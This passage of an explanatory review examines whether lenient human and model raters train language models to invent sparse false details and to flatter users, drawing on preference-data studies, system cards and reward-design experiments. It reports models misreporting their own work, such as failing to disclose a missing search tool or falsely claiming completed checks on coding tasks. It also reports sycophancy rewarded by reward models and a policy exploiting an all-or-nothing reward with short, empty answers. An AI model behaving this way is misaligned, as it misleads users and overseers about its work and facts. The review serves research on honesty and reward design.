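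GPT-4o flagged such problems in only a few percent of texts. When El and Zou trained Qwen on the winning drafts alone, misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, and disinformation in its social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.0%. Falsehood increased in five of the six combinations of model and task. In the sixth, Llama's social media posts, it fell from 7.8% to 6.6%.

Picking the better of two drafts can at most about double the share of a rare trait in the training examples, so such weak selection should produce small increases. The share of flagged posts from Qwen more than doubled, which chance or the fine-tuning itself would have to explain. The figures count flagged texts, not errors per text, so they can't show whether a second fabrication reduced approval more than the first.

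### Causes that involve no rater

Naboulsi found an increase in fabricated citations after post-training. Post-training combines several stages, and any of them could have caused the increase, so even a clear rise in fabrication wouldn't show that raters caused it.

Some false claims come from pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false content. At a dose of 1,000, the models gave the false answer to direct questions at least 95.8% of the time. In a game that depended on the same facts, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with models trained on true content. The training produced these errors without a rater. The gap between the two results is also a reason for caution about measures like the Bullshit Index, because a model's answer to a direct question may be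 a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

*PretrainRL* (2026) proposes correcting factual errors at this early stage with DPO, using true answers as the preferred ones and the model's own wrong answers as the rejected ones. DPO could therefore discourage or encourage fabrication, depending on which answers the training pairs mark as preferred.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, could also teach fabrication. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on accurate, expert-written biographies of chemists it has never read about. To imitate them, the model must state facts for which it has no basis, and it may do the same for other chemists. The available evidence is indirect. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined five models that had learned to reason only by imitation, mostly of stronger models. Each model's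 average accuracy on two factual tests was lower than that of its starting model, by 0.4 to 9.6 percentage points. Yao and colleagues suspect that the models copied the form of reasoning without using it to search their knowledge, so training on unfamiliar facts is only one possible explanation.

Reinforcement learning on final answers alone can also encourage fabrication. A program that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, and it doesn't penalize an invented step if the answer is right. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) found more hallucination in six reasoning models than in their ordinary counterparts, though four of the six had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, not through reinforcement learning of their own. Li and Ng also read 200 answers that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong and its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, got right, and traced most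 of the errors to false reasoning steps. They prove that a model which always gives the same wrong answer receives no learning signal, because it never earns a reward. This proof does more to explain why such errors persist than why they increase.

Yao and colleagues provide a cleaner test with three models that had reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. All three lost accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and one fell from 45.4% to 15.5%. This supports Li and Ng, since the training involved no preference rater. But all four models that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning gained accuracy. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, scored 28.5% on the harder SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

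The two studies disagree about the same pair of models, perhaps partly because accuracy and fabrication can rise together. A model might answer 24 of 100 questions correctly, answer 36 wrongly and decline 40. If it answers 28 correctly and 72 wrongly after training, its accuracy has improved, but its false answers have doubled. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but treats the effect of the complete training sequence as unsettled.

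### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies the penalty for the first false claim while holding the rest of the reward fixed. A researcher could do this with biographies of people for whom she has a full reference file. She would first question the starting model to find facts it doesn't know, then write prompts that ask about either two or five of them, such as a prize, a thesis title or a birthplace.

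To hold quality fixed, the researcher could replace each false claim with a true one of the same length before a reward model scores the answer. True and false details would then earn the same credit, say 0.10 each. A fact checker with the reference file would count the false claims in the original answer, and the researcher would subtract a penalty based on that count. The table shows how many details a reward-maximizing model should invent under four penalties if it can otherwise only leave the gap unfilled.

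| Penalty for the first false claim | Penalty for each later one | Inventions with two gaps | Inventions with five gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.07 | 0.07 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Only first-error tolerance (top row) predicts a single fabrication no matter how many gaps there are, so testing for it requires varying the number of gaps.

The researcher would train the same starting model under each penalty, keeping the KL penalty fixed and using several random seeds. She would then measure the number of false claims per answer, the share of claims that are false, answer length, and how often the model abstains. She could also ask the model about each invented detail directly, to test whether training had lowered the confidence at which it makes a claim.

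Two further arms would test whether only the expected penalty matters, meaning the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the deduction. In one, the fact checker would miss half the false claims at random, and in the other it would catch them all but deduct half as much. The results could differ because a model might learn less reliably from rare large penalties than from frequent small ones.

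Models of the size used in the other experiments would be enough for a first attempt. Building a fact checker that counts small errors reliably would be harder, because a checker that misses plausible errors would bring back the leniency the experiment is meant to control. A last arm could use a reward model trained on people's ordinary votes, with no added penalty. Comparing the fabrications in this arm with the four patterns would indicate which kind of penalty real raters apply.

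## Sycophancy and invented details in finished models

Until someone runs such an experiment, the other evidence comes from models that companies have released. Outsiders seldom know exactly what the raters of these models rewarded, so they have to infer this from the models' errors, public preference data and the companies' accounts.

Sycophancy has received the most study. Leniency should also be greatest there, because a rater who shares the user's false belief has no reason to doubt an answer that repeats it. Such a rater will almost never detect the falsehood and may even mistake a correction for an error, in which case the true answer loses reward.

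### Do raters vote for agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, were the first to analyze preference data for sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of crowd workers' choices, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the others constant.

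Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. An answer that wins 56% of the time has a reward 0.24 units higher than its rival's, so agreement could add up to that much. The crowd in Wu and Aji's experiment deducted about 0.10 for one invented detail. The comparison is rough because the raters and tasks were different, but it suggests that the gain from agreeing with the user could outweigh the penalty for a small falsehood.

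This analysis didn't separate agreement with false beliefs from agreement with true ones, though a good answer should agree with true beliefs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in three datasets. These were HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena (a public website where users compare two models' answers), and Community Alignment (in which raters from five countries choose among four answers). A model judge graded how far each answer endorsed the user's claim, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and whether the claim deserved endorsement.

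| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable answer, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak and found it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. They conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that models flatter users because raters generally like flattery.

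A weak preference can still matter after optimization. Winning 59% of the time corresponds to a lead of about 0.36, and with β = 5 that would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about six. Some of the lead presumably comes from other good qualities of the agreeable answers. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general.

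Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who wrote the prompt will reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they are more likely to share the misconception. For invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where voters ask their own questions, and by 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where crowd workers judged as if they had written the requests. In Community Alignment, the preferred answer was less agreeable by 2.3 points. This ordering fits the conjecture, but across all claims the margin was slightly larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena, and the datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions.

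### What reward models do with a user's mistake

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. To get a persuasive sycophantic reply, they generated 4,096 drafts and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This probably reflects detail as much as agreement, since the bare correction explained nothing. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored below it 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who judged replies to other people's misconceptions without internet access, also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

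Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to select from as many as 32 ordinary drafts, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. But some kinds became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

Another test used drafts from a model instructed to be sycophantic. Given 4,096 drafts for each of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic one about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have had to do so only about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic draft even though a truthful one was available.

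Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap directly, using factual questions where the user either adds a wrong guess or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct the user, then scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

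Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward had favored agreement and fell on the others. This confirms that the gap carries over from one model's answers to another's. It doesn't show that raters' beliefs caused the gap, because they used the same reward model to measure the gap and to choose among the answers. They also acknowledge that answers written under an instruction to agree may sound more encouraging, and that the reward models may have rewarded that tone rather than the agreement.

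In all these tests, the falsehood is the main point of the reply. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and suggests that it can. If the model agrees, a rater who knows the answer will see the error immediately. A small fabrication, such as a false prize in the eleventh sentence of a biography, is easier to miss.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a released product also involves wholesale agreement with users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

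According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

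This is evidence from a widely used product that rewarding approval can make a model's behavior worse when nothing else in the reward counteracts it. However, it is OpenAI's early assessment of several changes made at once, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI doesn't mention invented details, but it does disclose that it had mostly used its hallucination tests to track progress, not to block releases, and it promised to change that.

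Sycophancy also has causes outside training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Since the models had not changed, a sycophantic answer alone doesn't show what raters rewarded during training.

### Small errors that models leave standing

In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues took 15 famous poems, credited each to the wrong poet, and asked five assistants to analyze them, using 300 prompts in all. Every assistant could name the right poet when asked directly, but they often repeated the wrong name without correcting it, for example by discussing a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's.

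Here the falsehood is one name in an otherwise usable answer, and the model has the information to avoid it. This was one of the kinds of sycophancy that increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. However, the user supplied the false name, so the model repeated it rather than inventing it. When the same reward model was used only to choose among drafts, the error became less common, so something in the training other than the reward model may explain the increase.

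More recent models often correct users, but the corrections are easy to miss. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), researchers from the University of Washington and five other institutions gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, false statements taken from exam questions in five languages. Some prompts were direct questions about whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for study resources on it or a professor asked for papers.

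Most of the models questioned the false statement less often when the user asked for resources than when the user asked whether it was true. When the user asked for resources, 65.3% of answers contained some pushback. Answers to these requests averaged 46.7 lines, and any pushback took up only two or three lines. Usually, fewer than half of the answers that pushed back said outright that the statement was wrong. The rest used softer wording, such as calling it an oversimplification. Of all the answers, 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, and the pushback usually came second.

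The researchers then had 300 crowd workers rate the statements before and after reading such answers. Even after an explicit refutation with no praise, English speakers rated only 46.7% of the false statements inaccurate, and German speakers 43.8%. After indirect pushback, both figures were about 29%. Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback changed ratings significantly.

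Some participants may have noticed the correction but not believed it, and the statements were about difficult academic subjects. Still, if readers often miss or discount a sentence telling them a claim is false, they are unlikely to be better at recognizing a false claim that comes without a warning. Raters who read this way would also give the model little credit for correcting the user, so leaving the error alone would earn nearly as much reward.

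These failures are mostly omissions. A model that lists resources for a false statement leaves the user's error uncorrected, but it may not add an error of its own, so invented details need to be measured separately.

### Counting false claims and counting faulty answers

Developers report invented details in two main ways: as the share of claims that are false, and as the share of answers that contain a false claim. The two can differ enormously. If each claim is false with probability *e*, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one false claim with probability

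$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

If 1% of a model's claims are false, errors are independent, and each answer contains 50 claims, 39% of answers will contain at least one false claim. A developer could truthfully describe such a model as 99% accurate or as making an error in about two out of five answers.

Clustered errors would change the share of answers that contain a false claim, but not the average number of false claims per answer. In this example, that average is 0.5. If false claims always came in groups of five, only 10% of answers would contain any.

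OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the August 2025 GPT-5 system card, gives both measures for four models. A system card is the safety and performance report that a developer publishes with a model. The answer-level figure counts only major false claims. The third and fourth columns below are calculated from the chart, assuming that every answer has the average number of claims and that errors are independent.

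| Model | False claims | False claims per answer (calculated) | Answers with any false claim (calculated) | Answers with a major false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 0.34 | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 1.12 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 0.63 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 1.01 | 66% | 20.6% |

By this calculation, close to three in ten gpt-5-thinking answers could contain an error, although the two published figures are nearly equal and could give the impression that only about one in twenty does. Most of the difference would then be answers with errors the grader considered minor, the kind that lenient raters would forgive. Clustering could also account for some of the difference.

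OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3 and gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, false claims per answer fell by 70%, while the share of answers with a major false claim fell by 78%. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the declines were 38% and 44%. Major errors fell slightly more than errors overall. Raters who punish large errors and overlook small ones would produce this pattern, but so would better knowledge of the central facts that users usually ask about.

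Figures from different system cards are hard to compare. The news site Aigazine reports that in the GPT-5.2 card, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were false and 5.8% of its answers contained a major error. The same card lists 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, which had scored 4.5% and 4.8% in August. The first rate fell by three-quarters and the second rose by half for nominally the same model, so the prompts, the grading or the length of the answers must have changed.

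The two measures diverged again for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), as Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT 5.5*, found individual claims "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. If the first figure means each claim was 23% less likely to be false, and errors are independent, GPT-5.5 would have to make roughly 20–25% more claims to explain the difference, and the number of false claims per answer would have hardly changed.

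So if a model becomes more accurate but also makes more claims, its answers can contain about as many falsehoods as before, though these make up a smaller share of the claims. A reward for detail would encourage this. The fuller answer may also serve users better, since most of what it adds is true.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model's answers contained any error and how often it repeated an error that a user had flagged. Both rates were substantially lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI drew the test conversations from those that users had flagged for factual errors, and it warns that the rates are much higher than in normal use.

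This choice of conversations also matters for sparse fabrication because users can flag only the errors they notice. Conversations in which a false prize went unnoticed are missing from the test unless the user caught some other error. The first measure partly makes up for this by counting any error in the new answer, but the topics still come from conversations where a user noticed a mistake.

Benchmarks of short factual questions avoid that problem, but they can't measure density, because each answer contains one claim. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of the questions in one such benchmark correctly. On a harder multilingual test, it had the lowest rate of wrong answers, 12.1%, and tended to say that it was unsure. A model that abstains this readily has not simply learned that guessing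 is rewarded, though it might still guess inside a long biography.

### Invented citations and the people who let them through

When an invented reference appears in an otherwise sound document, a model made it up and a person submitted it. This makes it a less clear example of sparse fabrication than it seems. Counts of invented references in published papers, such as those in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measure the combined result of both actions.

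Suppose one model invents 2% of the references in a set of papers, and the human authors catch none of them. Another model invents 20%, and the authors replace nine out of ten of the invented references with real ones. Readers will find that 2% of the references are invented in both sets of published papers, although the second model fabricates ten times as often as the first.

The sparse pattern could therefore come from the checking rather than the model. When Naboulsi measured model output directly, 56.7% of citations were fabricated after post-training. At that rate, a list of ten references would contain five or six fabricated ones, and an author who checked even two or three would probably discover the problem. Authors are also more likely to remove a reference with an absurd title than one that combines a real journal with a plausible name, so the fabrications that remain will look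 subtler than the model's typical output.

A count of precedents that models invented for court filings includes only those that the lawyer missed and the opposing side or the judge caught. The count can rise because models invent more, because more lawyers use them, or because courts have started checking. A lawyer's request also tends to reveal the answer she wants, such as a precedent that supports her client, so an invented case that provides it is both a fabrication and a form of agreement.

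Researchers have to check every reference in the model's unedited drafts to isolate its contribution. They can measure the human contribution by giving people drafts with a known number of invented references and counting how many remain in the finished work.

### Would a more accurate model look the same?

A model that simply became more accurate would also make sparse errors. In the example with 1% false claims and 50 claims per answer, 60% of answers contain no false claim, 31% contain one and 9% contain more. Among the faulty answers, 77% contain exactly one false claim. Most errors would therefore be isolated mistakes in good answers, even if every rater had punished every false claim severely, so a low error density is no evidence that a model learned from lenient raters. Several other observations could help distinguish the two explanations.

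One test is to compare how many details a model invents in different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a biography has five gaps in the model's knowledge, and the model fills each one with an invention 20% of the time, independently. It will average one invention per biography, but 33% of its biographies will contain none, 41% one and 26% two or more. A model that has learned that the first invention is penalized lightly and the second heavily could have the same average but make exactly one invention nearly every time. Researchers would have to sample the same prompt repeatedly, because differences in difficulty between prompts would hide the pattern. They would also have to rule out the possibility that each added detail brings a smaller gain than the last, which would produce the same pattern.

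Another question is whether errors concentrate where checking is hard. Comparing error rates on easy-to-check and hard-to-check facts isn't enough, because facts that are hard to look up are usually also rare in the training text, so even a model trained by perfect raters would get them wrong more often. A researcher could choose two groups of facts, one easy for raters to look up and the other hard, on which the model was equally unreliable before preference training. If the model stated a falsehood in 20% of cases in each group, and training lowered the rate to 5% for the easy facts but left it at 20% for the hard ones, the raters would have failed to correct the model on the hard facts. If the rate for the hard facts rose to 30%, training would have made fabrication more common where raters were least likely to catch it. The rate should count falsehoods per opportunity to state one, including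 cases where the model abstains, so that it rises if the model starts giving false answers instead of abstaining.

The most informative evidence would show a model making claims that go against its own estimate of their truth, which the Bullshit Index was meant to measure in the shopping experiment. Such evidence already exists for sycophancy, where models have failed to use knowledge they had. The assistants that discussed Sylvia Plath could name John Donne, and most of the models in *Pushback in a Haystack* rejected false statements more often when asked about them directly. Starting an answer with "Wait a minute" also made models push back more, in some cases as often as under direct questioning, though sometimes they then objected to true statements too.

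The closest evidence on invented details in the recent system cards comes from tests of how models report their own work. OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a web search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final message didn't disclose this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a separate test, which looked for false reports of completed actions or checks on coding tasks, Sol misled the user four times as often as Astra. Ignorance is unlikely to explain either result, because a model's record of its own session shows which tools it had and what it did with them. The tests deliberately provoke this behavior, so they don't measure how common it is, and they can't show whether raters taught it. The equivalent test for invented details would be to ask a model directly about each prize in the biographies it wrote.

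## Reward designs that change the penalty for a false claim

If lenient rewards encourage fabrication, stricter ones should reduce it. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models on rewards that count false claims. Usually, a second model checks each answer against web pages or a supplied document. The designs differ in how heavily they penalize one false claim and in whether that penalty depends on the rest of the answer.

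### One false claim in twenty

Suppose the chemist's biography now contains 20 claims, of which 19 are true and one is an invented prize. A proportional reward, which equals the share of supported claims, is 19/20 = 0.95, so the invented prize lowers the reward by 0.05. If the model adds 20 true but trivial claims, such as that the chemist worked in a laboratory, the reward rises to 39/40 = 0.975, and the prize lowers it by only 0.025.

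This reward also sets a minimum confidence for each new claim. Suppose *F* of an answer's *T* claims are true, and the model could add another that is true with probability *q*. The expected reward rises when

$$\frac{F+q}{T+1} > \frac{F}{T}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{F}{T}.$$

If the reward is the proportion of claims that are true, adding a claim raises the expected reward only when the claim's chance of being true exceeds the accuracy of the answer so far. A biography that is 95% accurate gains only from claims that are more than 95% likely to be true, but one that is 30% accurate gains from a claim with a 40% chance. The reward therefore encourages riskier claims when the answer is already poor. It also gives the model no reason to write more than one safe sentence, since a single true claim already earns the maximum.

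*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adds credit for detail and quality:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}].$$

The last term pays out when a language model judges the answer better than a reference model's answer to the same question, and λ and μ set the weights. The detail term lowers the bar for a new claim. In the 20-claim biography, the bar is 90% if λ is zero, 82% if λ is 0.1 and 44% if λ is 1. (These weights are illustrative.)

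An all-or-nothing reward gives one point if the checker finds no false claim and zero otherwise. If the checker detects the invented prize, the biography scores zero, no matter how much true trivia it includes. But the score can't fall any further if the model also invents a thesis title and a birthplace. The table compares the three designs, with λ = 0.1 and the quality term left out.

| Answer | Proportional | Accuracy plus detail | All-or-nothing |
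|---|---|---|---|
| 1 true claim | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 20 true claims | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1 |
| 19 true, 1 false | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 39 true, 1 false | 0.975 | 1.32 | 0 |
| 15 true, 5 false | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0 |

With credit for detail, the long biography with a false prize scores higher than the shorter one with no errors.

The all-or-nothing reward has another weakness under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm most of these studies use. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer contains a false claim, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, even if one answer has a single error and another has ten. With eight answers per prompt, only about 8% of groups contain both a pass and a failure when each answer has a 1% chance of passing, compared with 57% when the chance is 10%.

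### The binary retrieval-augmented reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared an all-or-nothing reward with a proportional one. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, two open reasoning models that had already completed their normal training. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept those whose answers contained checkable facts.

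For each prompt, the researchers searched Google using the answer already in the collection and saved up to ten web pages. They discarded prompts that yielded fewer than three pages. During training, a keyword search picked the eight saved passages most relevant to the model's new answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared the whole answer with them. The answer received a reward of 1 if this verifier found no contradiction and 0 if it found any.

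The researchers tried four other kinds of training for comparison. Three used VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each one against retrieved passages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated the most accurate of eight answers it had written. In DPO, it learned to prefer the more accurate of two answers of similar length. In reinforcement learning with VeriScore, the reward depended on the share of claims that the passages supported. The fourth was reinforcement learning with a model judge's rating of overall quality, from 0 to 10, as the reward.

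The table shows the average share of false claims in biographies and in descriptions of other people, places and things. It also shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4.1 judged the answers to general requests.

| Training | False claims, 8B | AlpacaEval, 8B | False claims, 4B | AlpacaEval, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 | 66.2% | 41.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 55.7 | 63.8% | 41.2 |
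| DPO | 53.4% | 53.0 | 58.7% | 39.6 |
| Judge's rating | 65.4% | 55.0 | 68.1% | 42.3 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 46.9% | 38.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 53.9 | 37.7% | 43.0 |

The judge's rating was the only reward that increased the share of false claims, and it did so in both models. In one example, correcting the factual error in an answer raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 points. The instructions to the judge may matter here. Gao and colleagues gave model judges detailed criteria, and those judges took off more than five points for a planted error.

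For the 8B model, the runs with the judge's rating and the all-or-nothing reward used the same starting model and algorithm, but their fabrication rates ended 28 percentage points apart. The reward evidently has a large effect on how much a model fabricates. But a strict reward would reduce fabrication whatever its cause, so the drop doesn't show that lenient raters were the cause. Most of the false claims predated this training, and the judge's rating added only 3.5 percentage points to the rate.

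The all-or-nothing reward worked mainly by getting the model to make fewer claims. The average biography from the 8B model shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims therefore fell from about 21 per biography to five. The model trained on VeriScore also made fewer false claims, but Chen and colleagues found that this was partly because it wrote trivially true general statements. They also warn that a model can raise this score by adding correct but irrelevant facts, which is the padding we would expect from the 20-claim example.

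The all-or-nothing reward can also be exploited, because an answer with almost no content contains no contradictions and so receives full reward. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the model wrote short, uninformative answers and scored lower on AlpacaEval. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. The main 8B run also used 0.001, but its AlpacaEval score did not drop, so the problem presumably occurred in the 4B model.

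Answers would become somewhat shorter even at the exact optimum. An all-or-nothing reward multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor there, so passing answers keep their relative frequencies, but short answers are more likely to pass. Suppose the untuned model writes ten claims half the time and 30 the other half, and 5% of its claims are false. About 60% of the short answers pass, compared with 21% of the long ones, so short answers make up 74% of those that pass.

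### Does an all-or-nothing reward remove the leniency?

Chen and colleagues write that their reward penalizes any incorrect content, however the model phrases it. But the verifier's instructions allow full marks for an answer that contains information missing from the pages, as long as the pages don't contradict it. If no page lists the chemist's prizes, an invented prize goes unpenalized. A false birth year is more likely to be penalized, because a page about her probably gives the real one.

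The choice of pages and prompts probably makes this worse for obscure subjects. The researchers found the pages by searching for an existing answer, so the pages are likely to cover what that answer mentioned but may omit anything else a new answer brings up. They also discarded prompts with few pages, which removed many of the subjects a model would know least about.

The test, however, was stricter than the reward, because it counted a claim as false unless the retrieved evidence supported it. The all-or-nothing reward produced the fewest false claims by that standard too. One possible reason is that the model can't predict which inventions a page will contradict, so training reduces invention in general. This reward also gives no credit for detail, so *b* is zero in the condition for adding a detail, and even a very low detection rate means that inventing one lowers the expected reward.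 If a developer combined this reward with one that favors fuller answers, *b* would be positive again, and inventing details that no page mentions would raise the expected reward.

About five of the 13.6 claims in the trained model's average biography still lacked support. Some of those were probably true, because the test checked them against only ten 100-word passages. The untrained model got most of its claims wrong, so the study mainly shows how the reward affects a model that fabricates heavily. It is weaker evidence about a model that adds one false prize to an otherwise accurate biography.

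The results also don't show that the all-or-nothing rule itself caused the improvement. The researchers stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 steps to protect the model's other abilities, while the all-or-nothing run typically lasted 2,000. VeriScore also deducts for unsupported claims, which the all-or-nothing verifier ignores, so the two rewards define errors differently. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both rewards as baselines, and its VeriScore reward includes terms for detail and relevance. Chen and colleagues mention no such terms in their version. If theirs had none, that could explain part of its poor AlpacaEval score.

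The researchers tested three intermediate designs: the share of claims that no page contradicts, a 0–10 rating from the same verifier, and a VeriScore reward that gives one point if at least half the claims have support. They report that the model exploited the first two and that the third made its answers less useful. No version required support for every claim.

In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards on models whose errors were sparser. The model answers from a supplied document, and a claim counts as an error if the document contradicts or doesn't support it. On FinLLM-Eval, a test of financial questions, an average of 2.77% of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong, but 95% of groups of eight answers included at least one with an error.

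They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO on three tasks, using the same checker for both rewards. The table shows the share of answers with no errors.

| Task and model | Untrained | All-or-nothing | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, 8B | 68.2% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| RAGTruth, 8B | 40.4% | 89.8% | 92.0% |
| FinLLM-Eval, 8B | 34.6% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| ConFiQA, 4B | 80.3% | 97.8% | 88.0% |
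| RAGTruth, 4B | 62.2% | 89.8% | 93.1% |
| FinLLM-Eval, 4B | 57.1% | 82.0% | 78.2% |

With the larger model, the proportional reward produced a slightly higher share of error-free answers than the all-or-nothing reward on all three tasks, even though the all-or-nothing reward directly targets that share. The proportional reward gives credit for cutting three errors to one, which may have made learning easier. With the smaller model, the results were mixed. The all-or-nothing reward also reduced informativeness more in five of the six cases. For the 4B model on RAGTruth, the informativeness score fell to 21% of the untrained model's level under the all-or-nothing reward, compared with 51% under the proportional reward.

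One of Chen and colleagues' findings partly reappeared. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, compared the answers on two of the tasks with those from a third method. The 8B model won 45% and 44% of these comparisons when trained on the all-or-nothing reward, and 37% on each task when trained on the proportional reward. The all-or-nothing answers therefore seem to have read better, even though they contained less information. With the 4B model, the all-or-nothing reward did slightly better than the proportional one on RAGTruth but much worse on FinLLM-Eval.

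A reward loss of one part in twenty seems to be enough to suppress sparse errors when the checker has the right document and counts unsupported claims. These results therefore give little reason to think that only an all-or-nothing penalty can do so.

### Credit for "I don't know"

Another approach changes the reward a model gets for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues compare most tests of language models to exams that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing on such an exam can raise the score but can't lower it. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

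Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank that response below a fair answer with fabricated details. They argue that adding separate hallucination tests won't solve the problem while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer that is correct with probability *q* then has a positive expected score when

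$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > t.$$

The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3.) Several human exams, including earlier versions of the SAT, have used similar deductions. Kalai and colleagues want the target written into the question so that the same model can adjust how readily it answers. They propose this for benchmarks, but a developer could use the same scores as a reward.

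The same reasoning gives a bar for any reward of this type. If a correct answer earns *c*, abstaining earns *a* and a wrong answer earns *w*, answering pays when

$$q > \frac{a-w}{c-w}.$$

| Reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Confidence needed |
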